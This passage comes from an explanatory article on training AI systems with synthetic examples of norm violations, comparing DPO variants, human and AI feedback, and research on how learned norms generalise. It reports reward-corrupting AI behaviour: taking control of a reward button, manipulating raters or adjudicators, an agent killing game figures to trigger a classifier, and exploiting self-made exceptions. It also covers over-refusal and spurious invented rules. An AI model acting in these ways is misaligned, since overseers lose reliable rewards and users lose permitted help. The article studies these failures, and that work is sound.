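APO-zero scores the two replies separately. Suppose training could either move the probabilities of the permitted and violating email replies to 0.10 and 0.01, or keep the permitted one at 0.20 and lower the violating one to 0.02. The permitted reply is 10 times as likely as the violating one in both cases, so DPO gives them the same loss. With $\beta = 1$, APO-zero gives −0.24 for the first and −0.33 for the second, so it favours keeping the permitted reply at 0.20.

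Two papers from 2026 propose other changes to training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* proves that a loss must meet a certain condition to resist displacement, but not that meeting it is sufficient. It also presents a loss that meets the condition, SquaredPO, which reduced displacement in experiments and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, did better than two losses designed to prevent displacement on a general preference dataset, but this comparison did not test whether models obey a norm.

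### Finding the step that went wrong

A violating output usually contains a lot of acceptable material. A reply that reveals the £40,000 may begin with an ordinary greeting, and training that contrasts whole replies makes the greeting less likely too. The best evidence on this problem comes from mathematics. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained models on synthetic solutions with wrong final answers.

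In one study, researchers had stronger models write new problems with correct solutions and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on them. These models then wrote their own solutions, and a program checked the final answers. When the researchers paired correct and incorrect solutions in the standard way and trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), the models did no better than when trained on correct solutions alone.

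A second method looks for the step where a solution goes wrong. It has the model complete the solution many times from each step and estimates $Q_i$, the chance of reaching the right answer after step $i$. The advantage of a step is the change it makes to this chance:

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

If the chance of success is 80% after the second step and 10% after the third, the third step has an advantage of −0.7. The method cuts off the incorrect solution after the first step with the lowest estimated chance of success, and DPO contrasts this fragment with a correct solution.

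Models trained on these pairs performed about as well as if they had trained on eight times as many synthetic problems with correct solutions alone. Training on a model's own correct solutions was equivalent to only doubling the number of problems. It could also reinforce useless or mistaken steps in solutions that happened to reach the right answer, and the step-by-step negative examples helped remove those steps.

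This is strong evidence that the construction of negative examples matters, but it is about correctness rather than norms. A program can easily check a final answer, while people may disagree about whether a hint counts as disclosure. A model can also correct an arithmetic mistake later in its solution and still reach the right answer, but it can't undo a violation once an email has revealed the client's limit.

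## How does this differ from learning from human feedback?

In learning from human feedback, people can judge a violation only after the policy has produced one, whereas a generator can create synthetic examples of violations that no policy has committed yet. The two methods still share many steps, and developers often mix them.

### From comparisons to a policy

Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) uses this to explain why comparisons between answers work well as training data. Learning from human feedback starts from a language model that can already follow instructions.

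The developer samples two replies to the same prompt. In the email example, a supplier asks what the client is willing to pay, and the model's two replies are "The client has offered £35,000" and "A little more might be possible". A person marks the first as better. In some interfaces the person also rates how much better it is, but training usually uses only the choice.

The developer then trains a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$. The Bradley-Terry model converts two of these scores into the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$:

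$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where the person chose $y^+$ over $y^-$. If the permitted reply scores 2 and the hint 0.5, the predicted probability of the person's choice is 82% and the loss is 0.20. With the scores reversed, the loss would be 1.70.

Finally, the policy writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy that pursues its score too hard can end up with replies that score well but that people dislike. Developers therefore usually penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model:

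$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Direct preference optimization uses the same comparisons but skips the reward model.

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so no particular score means "forbidden". As Lambert points out, the chosen reply only has to be better than the alternative, and both can be wrong. If the two replies are "The client could go to £40,000" and "A little more might be possible", a person will probably choose the second, which only hints. The comparison teaches the reward model that the hint is better, but not that both replies break the rule.

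A violation label shows whether a single reply breaks a rule, which a comparison between two replies does not show. But people can also give such labels, and machines can produce comparisons, as RLCD does with its contrasting prompts.

### Comparing the methods

AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human judge, lies between the two methods.

| | Human feedback | AI feedback | Synthetic negative examples |
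|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the behaviour? | Usually the policy or a related model | Usually the policy or a related model | Usually a planner, simulator or language model |
| Who judges it? | People | A language model | A program, a language model or the instruction given to the generator |
| Are rare or dangerous violations represented? | Only if someone provokes them or the policy happens to commit them | Only if someone provokes them or the policy happens to commit them | Yes, if the developer thinks of them |
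| Cost per example | About $1 to more than $10 | Less than $0.01 | Mainly computing time |
| Closeness to the agent's own behaviour | High if the data are recent | High if the data are recent | Varies with the generator |
| Typical errors | Inconsistent judgements | The same misjudgement repeated | Mislabelled examples and missing kinds of violation |

The prices are Lambert's estimates for 2026, and they matter most for rare violations. Suppose the email model reveals a client's limit in one reply out of 1,000. People who judge 10,000 replies at $1 each will see about ten leaks, or $1,000 per leak. A generator told to leak the limit can write thousands of examples for less.

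The errors in human and synthetic feedback are harder to compare. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data have low noise and high bias. Suppose nine people label a reply and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. Their majority verdict is then wrong only about 2% of the time. But an AI judge that misses hints will probably miss them every time, even if it labels the reply nine times. AI judges also tend to favour their own replies over those of other models.

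Results can also depend on how much the generator differs from the policy. *More is Less* (2025) compared ways of making synthetic preference data for six language models. Data that combined replies from several models worked well for general tasks but poorly for safety, which models learned better from their own outputs. This is possibly because a violation written by another model differs from the policy's replies in style as well as content, so the policy can learn to avoid the style. A developer can reduce this risk by having the policy write its own violations.

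### What people still do

Automation usually changes which decisions people make; someone still has to write the rule, choose the cases and check at least some of the labels. Lambert describes Anthropic's Constitutional AI as the earliest documented use of synthetic data for this kind of training at scale. In this method, people write a list of principles. A model criticizes and revises its own answers to follow them, and developers train it on the revised answers. A model then compares pairs of replies according to the principles, and its choices replace human comparisons in training the reward model.

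People can also set the standard before a machine applies it. Eight people first labelled some of the sentences in *HarmThoughts* (2026), a dataset of harmful behaviour in language models' written reasoning. They discussed their disagreements with the researchers and refined the definitions. The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 examples of the human labels, and it labelled the rest.

*BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, had people check labels produced by a language model. Ten people judged each sampled item after reading the relevant rule. Their individual judgements matched the model's labels 88.1% of the time for the original requests, but only 72.6% for replies. The figure for replies matters more for training a policy, because a policy's violations occur in its replies. Some of the mismatch may reflect disagreement among the people, so it isn't simply the model's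 error rate.

Researchers have also sent hard cases to people for labelling and the rest to a model. Lambert reports that this mixture can outperform either source alone on a broad range of tests, but that nobody has established the best balance across all domains.

### Can synthetic comparisons replace human ones?

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained a judge without any human comparisons. The judge is a language model that reads two answers, explains its reasoning and chooses the better one. The method starts with a request written by a person and has four steps:

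1. A language model answers the request.
2. The model writes a similar request with a different meaning and answers that one well. This answer becomes the bad answer to the original request.
3. The judge compares the two answers up to 15 times. The system keeps one explanation that leads to the intended verdict, or discards the pair if there is none.
4. The researchers train the judge on the explanations they kept, then repeat the process with the improved judge.

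If the original request is "What is the client willing to pay?", the altered one might be "When is the client willing to pay?" A clear answer about dates would then be a bad answer to the original request. As in RLCD, the label comes from how the system made the example, but the model never has to write badly on purpose.

The researchers tested the judge on RewardBench, which measures how often a judge picks the better of two answers.

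| Training data for the judge | Overall | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 75.4% | 69.2% |
| Synthetic, one round | 83.9% | 85.7% |
| Synthetic, five rounds | 88.3% | 91.5% |
| Human-labelled HelpSteer2, same type of judge | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Human-labelled HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's reward model | 88.8% | 92.8% |

A judge trained for five rounds on synthetic examples beat the same type of judge trained on human labels from HelpSteer2, and came close to NVIDIA's reward model. This is weaker evidence about norms than it seems, because the researchers chose 20,582 requests that involved reasoning, and the bad answers were off-topic rather than harmful. HelpSteer2 isn't a safety dataset either, since its raters scored qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The synthetically trained judge's score on safety questions still rose by 22 points,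 which suggests that it became better at comparing answers in general.

In another experiment, closer to a test of norms, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the starting model on people's choices between more and less harmful replies, and separately on the synthetic reasoning data. Training on the human choices gave a slightly better score on safety questions (87.0% against 84.2%) but a worse one overall (79.6% against 83.5%). These experiments measured how well judges compare answers, but did not test how a policy behaves after training on the judges' verdicts.

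Human relabelling can also improve safety classifiers. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) replaced the original labels of borderline prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Training classifiers on the relabelled data raised their average F1 score, which falls with both missed violations and false alarms, from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding people's descriptions of what each user intended to the training data raised it to 0.822. The gains are small, and the annotators agreed only moderately (0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

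*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) found that its automated safety judge was consistently biased towards calling replies unsafe. People relabelled as safe about 11% of the replies the judge had called unsafe, but disagreed with fewer than 2% of its "safe" labels. A policy trained on this judge's labels would probably learn to be too cautious. Collecting more labels from the judge wouldn't help, because most of its errors would still be safe replies labelled unsafe.

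More human labels do not always help either. Averaging nine people's labels removes errors only if they all apply the same standard. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts who rated chatbot replies about mental health often applied different standards. The intraclass correlation for ratings of how replies handled boundaries was 0.087, meaning only about 9% of the variation came from differences between the replies. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where safety matters most. An average of such ratings may not match any expert's view.

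### Whose norm does a label express?

If experts apply different standards, someone has to decide which one the labels should follow. With human feedback, that standard depends largely on the choice of raters and their instructions, while with generated labels it depends on who wrote the rule and how the labeller interprets it. For example, if a program marks every hint about a client's budget as disclosure, the policy learns the developer's view of hints, whether or not the client shares it.

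#### Norms from stories

Fiction can provide examples whose labels reflect a society's ideas of good behaviour. In the American children's comic strip *Goofus & Gallant*, Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so every description of their behaviour is already labelled good or bad. Frazier and colleagues trained a text classifier on the strip. The classifier was up to 90% accurate on the strip, and 83% and 85% accurate on two other collections of text.

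In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used this classifier to guide agents in three text-based games. In one game, a superhero can stop a bank robbery quickly through violence, or more slowly by questioning an informant and persuading the robbers to surrender. An agent trained only on the task reward favoured violence. Two agents whose task reward was multiplied by the classifier's output almost always took the peaceful route.

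Multiplication worked badly in another game, where a postal clerk stamps forms and loses reward by stopping to help people. Helping earns no task reward, and zero times any score is still zero. Both agents almost never helped. A third agent, which instead used the classifier to re-rank its possible actions, helped much more often but earned only about 40% of the highest task score.

The classifier was also sensitive to wording. Crowd workers wrote three descriptions of each action, and on average the classifier leaned towards calling "shoot robbers" acceptable and "go south" unacceptable. With one of the three sets of descriptions, a superhero agent mixed peaceful and violent actions.

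Even a perfect classifier would learn only the norms of the comic strip's writers. Al Nahian and colleagues warn that these are Western norms and that some may be out of date. Another society could use its own stories, but suitable collections are uncommon.

#### Norms from observed conduct

Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, learns norms from what people do. In a simulated burning warehouse, an agent earns its task reward by staying on a particular tile. Ten human demonstrations mostly ignore the tile and rescue lost workers. A neural network learns to tell the demonstrations from the agent's own behaviour, which provides a second reward, $f$, for acting as people do. The policy then maximizes

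$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \lambda\big(f(s_t,a_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big) + (1-\lambda)\, r_0(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $r_0$ is the task reward, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the norm, and the logarithm encourages varied behaviour. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent rescued workers and still spent time on its tile.

Nobody has to label violations, because the method compares the agent's own behaviour with the demonstrations, as inverse constrained reinforcement learning does. It can also teach a duty to act, such as a duty to rescue people, which is harder to convey through examples of forbidden actions. But Peschl assumes that the demonstrators obey the norms and that the norms don't conflict. If couriers regularly cut through the garden, an agent that learns from them will treat trespassing as normal.

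#### Norms from a court

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose that public institutions decide what counts as a violation. They start from negative human rights, which protect people from interference, such as the right to life or to property. They leave out positive rights, such as the right to education, because these require someone to provide something and are mainly the duty of states. They also expect countries to agree on a core of negative rights more easily than on human values in general.

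A phrase such as "the right to property" is too abstract to use for labelling examples. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore define behaviour as compliant with human rights if an adjudication system, such as a court or an international commission, would judge it to be. An AI system would learn to predict these judgements and reject plans that are likely to violate a right.

The definition covers hypothetical behaviour, so adjudicators could judge a synthetic violation without anyone being harmed. They would hear only a small share of cases, and most training data would come from approximations such as laws, human feedback and past judgments. The European Court of Human Rights alone has issued more than 60,000 judgments. Private companies would supply further examples under government supervision, much as lawyers now advise clients on what a court would probably decide.

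This gives people a way to challenge a label, which a comic strip or a set of demonstrations does not. If two companies disagree about whether a hint violates a client's privacy, a ruling can settle the question, and a later ruling can change the answer.

The system predicts an expected penalty, which depends on how likely and how serious a violation is. It blocks plans above a threshold and discourages the rest in proportion to their risk. To stop the task reward from outweighing a right, Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest a penalty of $R_{\max}/p$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest return the task can give. They describe $p$ as the minimum probability with which the system should respect the right, but the formula works only if $p$ is the highest acceptable risk of violating it.

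For the courier, $R_{\max}$ is 14. With $p = 0.01$ the penalty is 1,400, so a plan with more than a 1% risk of violation has an expected penalty greater than the most the courier could earn. With $p = 0.99$ the penalty is only about 14.1, so a plan with a 90% risk could still be better than staying in the depot.

Nobody has built the proposed framework. Past judgments mostly concern people, companies and governments, so they may not cover the ways AI systems cause harm, and they can contain the prejudices of their time. International negotiations could also weaken the list of protected rights. When the system is unsure, Bajgar and Horenovsky want it to choose a plan that is clearly permitted or ask a person.

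Bajgar and Horenovsky consider manipulation one of the main unsolved problems. A system that needs adjudicators to approve its behaviour has an incentive to influence them, just as a policy trained on human feedback can benefit from misleading its raters. They suggest letting later adjudicators, with better tools, revise earlier rulings and increase the penalties, but don't know how to stop a system from influencing those adjudicators too.

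## Does the learned norm cover violations nobody generated?

A generator produces only the kinds of violation that somebody thought to ask for, and for most norms, the examples will miss some kinds. The learned norm therefore has to generalise beyond them. It can fail by permitting violations that look different from the examples, or by forbidding harmless behaviour that looks similar.

### The nearest strategy left open

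Stuart Armstrong's 2017 proposal was an emergency measure, what he would try if superintelligent AI were six months away. In his example, an AI has to move a strawberry onto a plate, and a person inspects its work and presses a button to give the reward. Because the reward depends on the button, not the strawberry, a capable enough AI would get the most reward by taking control of the button or the person.

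Armstrong wants the AI to learn what the reward should have been. He would train it on four groups of examples:

- In ordinary examples, the AI completes the task or fails, and a sober, rested person rewards it accordingly.
- In dubious examples, the person was drunk, slipped, or pressed the button to get home sooner. Each reward gets a score from 1 (legitimate) through 0 (random) to −1 (the opposite of what the AI deserved).
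- In extreme examples, the AI really does something that corrupts the reward, such as cutting the button's wire or playing a tape that convinces the person the area is haunted.
- Hypothetical examples describe acts that nobody could safely stage, such as killing the person.

In the last two groups, the AI gets its reward but the label is still negative. Letting a superintelligent AI act out such examples could be dangerous, so a weaker AI would produce them and the stronger one would learn from the records.

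Armstrong raised the main objection himself. An AI that maximizes reward while avoiding the listed cases will take the best strategy that isn't too close to any of them, and this may be just as dangerous. He calls this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. People can't list every dangerous strategy because they lack the time and imagination.

Suppose the customer's garden contains a greenhouse with a door at each end. Driving through it takes 7 steps, for a return of 13, compared with 12 for the yard route. A planner generates 500 trespassing routes, all of them across the lawn, because its map shows the greenhouse as a solid building. After training with a large penalty, the courier avoids the lawn but drives through the greenhouse, and training on another 500 lawn routes would not change that.

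Armstrong replies that this is overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely to handle new ones. A program trained on photos of cats can recognise a cat that doesn't closely resemble any in the photos. Similarly, a courier trained on enough kinds of trespass might work out that the greenhouse is off limits too.

The comparison is imperfect because training a policy is a search for high-reward behaviour that the classifier permits, whereas nobody picks the test photos to fool the program. Suppose 100 forbidden routes are all better than the yard, and the classifier catches 99 of them. It is 99% accurate on forbidden routes chosen at random, but the courier finds the one it misses and trespasses on every trip.

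Armstrong was also still worried that the examples would lack variety. If all the cats in the training photos are black, it isn't clear what the program will do with a white one. He pictured behaviour as a space with many dimensions, in which good behaviour occupies a small region. Ideally the negative examples would surround that region, but people imagine variations of only a few things, so the examples probably cover only a few of the dimensions.

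A simple classifier shows why this matters. Let it score a route as $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $x$ lists the route's features and $w$ their weights. After an example with label $y$ (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise), training changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_j = \alpha\,\big(y - \sigma(w \cdot x)\big)\,x_j$$

If feature $j$ is 0 in every example, its weight never changes. Suppose one feature is "grass under the wheels" and another is "glass overhead". No training route passes under glass, so the weight for "glass overhead" stays at its starting value of 0, and the greenhouse gets the same score as the paved yard. A large neural network may do better if it already connects greenhouses with gardens, but it can't learn that connection from these examples.

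Armstrong suggests telling the learner what people know about the gaps. The learner could take into account that its negative examples cover few dimensions, and could treat some patterns as warning signs, such as an AI using different approaches for different people or behaving the same way whatever its task. He gives no algorithm for this and acknowledges that even the best method might not be good.

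He also expected the approach to work better for preventing extreme actions than for guiding behavior in unusual situations. People can supply many examples of an AI not taking over the world, but they have little idea what running the world well would look like.

### Learning the score bar instead of the rescue

To generalise better, the learner must pick up the right concept, but good results on familiar data don't guarantee that it has. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a simple feature that happens to accompany the intended one. A later experiment by Armstrong shows how this can happen with a classifier of rewards, and a classifier of violations can make the same mistake.

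In a small video game, human figures enter from the left and have to leave on the right. The player can clear the way by drilling through obstacles or by blowing up the leading figure, which kills it and anyone nearby. Each rescue makes a yellow score bar grow. A person played several rounds, and a classifier learned to recognise rescues from the ten frames before and after each one. It was almost perfectly accurate on examples held back from training.

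When an agent trained on the classifier's score, it blew up the humans one after another. Each explosion displays a large yellow frowning face, meant to tell human players they made a mistake. The face covers the score bar, and the classifier scored the face higher than a real rescue.

Armstrong diagnosed the error with synthetic cases that separate two events which always coincide in normal play. In some, a figure leaves safely but the score bar doesn't grow, and in others the bar grows but nobody leaves. The classifier rarely recognised the first kind as a rescue and responded much more often to the second, so it had mostly learned to detect the bar growing.

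The agent then corrected its reward without human help. It compared the high-scoring moments in its own play with the rescues in the training data. A second classifier told them apart at once, but took longer to distinguish the game's first ten levels from the next ten. This suggested that the agent was scoring a different kind of event, although it could also have found a better way to rescue people. The agent labelled those moments from its own play as negative examples and retrained the reward classifier. A policy trained on the new scores saved almost everyone.

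The correction improved the behaviour but apparently not the learned concept. In an informal check, a reader reran the code and found that the classifier's response to a growing bar without a rescue was 0.578 before the correction and 0.597 after. Its response to a rescue without a growing bar stayed near 0, and using up to 720 negative examples made no difference. The examples all came from actual play, where a rescue never happens without the bar growing, so they couldn't teach the classifier to separate the two. They covered the frowning face, but another trick that made the bar grow might still have worked.

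A developer could test the courier's classifier in the same way, with synthetic images of artificial turf in the yard and of the lawn under snow. If the classifier flags the turf but not the snowy lawn, it has learned to detect the color green rather than gardens.

In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a broader problem he calls model splintering, in which the concepts behind a goal or reward break down. For example, "grass" and "trespass" coincide on the courier's training routes but not at the greenhouse.

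### Creating an exception in order to use it

A classifier can learn the norm's exact wording and still permit behaviour that defeats its purpose. Suppose the customer lets couriers cross the garden when the yard gate is locked. Locking the gate takes the courier one extra step, so the garden route returns 13, still more than the yard's 12. The best policy is therefore to lock the gate and cross the garden on every trip. A labeller that applies the rule correctly marks every crossing as permitted, so the courier never receives a penalty.

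Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to adopting a dog during the COVID-19 lockdowns to get around restrictions on going outside. In a version of Pac-Man where eating ghosts is banned, Pac-Man is still allowed to eat an orange ghost next to him in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so he gains by walking up to orange ghosts.

In Alcaraz's terms, an exception "defeats" a norm. An agent may disregard a defeated norm in two situations. In the first, something outside the agent's control defeated the norm, and no compliant route leads to the goal. In the second, the agent itself defeated the norm while pursuing a goal by compliant means, and had no compliant way to avoid defeating it. Read literally, the formal definition requires both at once, but in the worked examples either is enough.

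To decide who defeated a norm, the agent learns a value $Q_D(s,a)$, which is 0 if it expects the norm to remain in force after action $a$ and −1 if it expects a defeat. The agent is responsible if it chose $a$ when a better action was available:

$$\exists x:\; Q_D(s,x) > Q_D(s,a)$$

Locking the gate has a value of −1 and leaving it alone has a value of 0, so a courier that locks the gate is responsible. If a neighbour has already locked it, every action has the same value and the courier is not responsible.

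Alcaraz's simplest remedy, Lex, ranks actions by three criteria in order:

1. Avoid outright violations.
2. Avoid disregarding norms that the agent itself defeated.
3. Maximize the task reward.

Lex-C adds two criteria before the task reward, first to reach as many goals as possible and then to comply even with norms that somebody else defeated. The courier now takes the yard, because the second criterion rules out the locked-gate trick before the task reward is considered. Lex-O also excuses the agent if it defeated the norm on a compliant route to another goal.

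Alcaraz tested these methods on six small examples.

| Situation | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement only if the road is blocked, and it is | Use the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but there is a longer detour | Take the detour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An energy system may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than its optimal share of a common pool | Use the full share and buy nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
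| The same, but it can give part of its share to neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| A tram may speed only if it is late, and earns more by waiting for passengers | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but at a busy stop where waiting serves a second goal | Wait, keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only Lex-O gets all six examples right. Each example has just a few states and no randomness, and Alcaraz designed both the examples and the remedies. The result therefore shows that the remedies work as intended, but not that they would work in a city. Lex-C and Lex-O also need a designer to identify the agent's goals.

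Another drawback is that Lex-C and Lex-O treat every exception as a last resort. If a neighbour locks the yard gate, both methods send the courier along the road, even though the customer may have sincerely meant to let the courier cross the garden. Alcaraz acknowledges that distinguishing such cases would take more expert knowledge. The remedies also don't cover collusion, in which one courier locks the gate for another.

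To teach this with negative examples, a developer has to generate longer ones. A crossing alone looks legitimate, so the example must also show the courier locking the gate, and the labeller must know who locked it.

### Norms in unfamiliar places

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar norm and follow it in new situations. A newcomer enters a simulated public place with 5 to 9 other agents. It has to reach a target, such as a counter or a seat, and then leave. A hidden norm applies to everyone, and a red X briefly marks any agent that breaks it. The norms are arbitrary, so an agent can't rely on knowing them already.

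| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Leave only by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | At most one agent may be in a marked zone |

Agents learn in a café. The researchers then test them there with new starting positions and goals, and in a layout they haven't seen, such as a bank or a library. In every test, the shortest route breaks the norm. An agent could avoid violations by standing still, so the main measure is joint success, which requires reaching both goals without a violation.

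#### Training with penalties

In the experiment closest to penalty training, Li and colleagues trained a separate deep Q-network on each norm for a million steps. The agent earned 10 for each goal and lost 0.1 per step, 5 per collision and 20 per violation. They also trained agents without the collision and violation penalties. They used both a plain network (MLP) and one that processes the map as an image (CNN).

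| Network | Penalties | Task success, café | Joint success, café | Task success, unseen layouts | Joint success, unseen layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | No | 100.0% | 6.7% | 23.7% | 2.0% |
| MLP | Yes | 10.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| CNN | No | 98.3% | 8.7% | 34.3% | 4.0% |
| CNN | Yes | 16.0% | 12.7% | 11.3% | 2.0% |

With penalties, the MLP's task success in the café fell from 100.0% to 10.7%. Its joint success rose only from 6.7% to 8.0%, or from 10 to 12 of 150 test episodes, which is too small a rise to count as clear progress. Both networks waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they did nothing but wait. They seem to have learned that moving was dangerous without learning which moves the norm forbade.

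The experiment removed the norm and collision penalties together, so it can't separate their effects. Some norms were also nearly impossible for these networks to learn. One forbids moving on four turns in a row, but the input records only the agent's last move, so the state isn't Markov for that norm.

The results on unseen layouts are weak evidence about norms in particular. Even agents trained without penalties had trouble completing the task there, so they had overfit to the café. Transfer was most clearly poor for the access norms, where joint success for the CNN trained with penalties fell from 44.4% in the café to 8.3% elsewhere.

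#### What worked better

Rewarding agents for each step towards the goal raised task success in the café to 39.0% for the MLP and 54.7% for the CNN, but didn't teach the agents the norm. Joint success hardly changed for the MLP, at 8.7%, and fell to 7.3% for the CNN.

Li and colleagues also tested seven language models without further training. Each model watched and took part for 200 steps, wrote down what it thought the norm was, and used that statement in the tests. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the deep Q-networks, but the four smaller models did worse, with joint success of at most 3.3% in the café. Claude Opus 5 had the highest joint success, at 55.3% in the café and 51.3% in unseen layouts. A norm stated in words seems to transfer well to a new map. Finding the norm is harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success in the café rose from 44.0% to 90.7%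 when the researchers told it the rule.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 33 norms and tested it on 17 others from the same families. The training task closest to learning from synthetic negative examples was Norm Judgment. Scripted agents, some of which ignored the norm, produced the behaviour, and the model had to say whether a move violated the norm. The environment supplied the correct answer.

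| Training task | Joint success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Choose the norm from a list | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choose a compliant action | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Judge whether a move is a violation | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Choose actions and judge violations | 13.7% | 44.1% |

Norm Judgment raised the model's accuracy at spotting violations of unfamiliar norms from 53.4% to 79.9%, but the model didn't get better at avoiding violations, and joint success stayed at zero. Combining this task with practice at choosing actions gave the highest joint success, 13.7%, although that is only 7 of 51 episodes.

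### Forbidding what is permitted

A learner can also acquire norms that don't exist. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) placed a learner among three experienced agents that collect apples and keep a river clean. The learner considered 68 possible norms and updated the probability of each as it watched the others. It adopted any norm whose probability reached 95%.

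When five of the norms were in force, the learner had adopted 83% of them after 300 steps. But only 32% of the norms it adopted were real, which means roughly four real norms and nine false ones. This share had fallen from 47% after 75 steps, when the learner had found only a quarter of the real norms.

Some of the false norms were nearly harmless because they overlapped with real ones. Others were what Oldenburg and Tan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the learner concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted. The other agents never broke this rule, but only because regular cleaning kept the river below that level.

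As a simplified example, suppose a courier repeatedly passes a junction with four equally good exits and never takes the one by the bakery. Each observed choice has a probability of 1/3 if that exit is forbidden and 1/4 if it isn't, so each trip multiplies the odds of a ban by 4/3. A learner that starts with a 5% probability of a ban passes 95% after 21 trips. If the courier avoids the exit because it is blocked by a trench that isn't on the learner's map, the learner has become almost certain of a ban that doesn't exist.

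Language models make similar mistakes in NormGym. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final statements, 43% were spurious, meaning they were neither part of the true norm nor implied by it. In one case the model described the required queue correctly but added areas that agents supposedly had to avoid. The model still completed 95.7% of its goals, so the extra rules rarely stopped it.

Observing permitted behaviour should help correct such errors, but the models made little use of it. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule that agents must not move within a distance of 6 of anyone from another group. It kept this rule for 56 steps while other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction, and revised it only after receiving a penalty itself.

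Chatbots make the same kind of error when they refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Mu and colleagues' rule-based rewards avoided most of the wrongful refusals that came with human-labelled safety data, so the over-refusal rate depends heavily on how developers train the model.

#### How near-misses help

Near-misses, permitted examples that closely resemble violations, reduce over-generalisation by ruling out norms that are too broad. Suppose the courier's training set contains one violation, crossing a lawn, and one permitted route, the road. At least three rules fit both examples, but they give different results for the greenhouse and for a grass verge outside the customer's fence.

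| Possible rule | Lawn | Road | Verge | Greenhouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep off grass | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Stay on the road | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Keep out of the customer's garden | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

A near-miss labelled "permitted", in which the courier crosses the verge, eliminates the first two rules. The learner no longer forbids the verge, and it now forbids the greenhouse, even though nobody generated a greenhouse violation. More examples of lawn crossings could not have eliminated either rule, because all three rules forbid crossing the lawn.

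A near-miss works only if it separates the learner's candidate rules. The rule "Keep off grass inside the fence" fits the lawn, road and verge examples, but still allows the agent into the greenhouse. To rule it out, the developer needs an example that also varies the surface, such as a violation on the garden's paved terrace.

The evidence from language models is less specific. Mu and colleagues stopped a model from refusing every safe request by adding examples in which refusing was wrong. This result supports including permitted cases, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from requests close to the boundary and how much from a better balance between refusals and answers.

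## Can negative examples do harm, and do positive examples work better?

Besides leaving gaps in a norm, examples of violations can teach a language model to commit those violations or to expect AI systems to behave that way. Whether the model learns either depends on how the training uses the text.

### Three uses of one violation

Suppose a developer has the leaked reply from the email example, "The client could go to £40,000", with no consent on file. Call the reply $y$ and the supplier's question $x$. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, minimizes

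$$-\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

If the model gives the leak a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6, and training lowers it by making the leak more likely.

The developer could instead write a news story about an email agent that leaked a client's limit, and train the model to predict the story. The formula is the same, with the story in place of the reply. But the model learns to continue a journalist's text rather than to answer a supplier, so any effect on its own replies is indirect.

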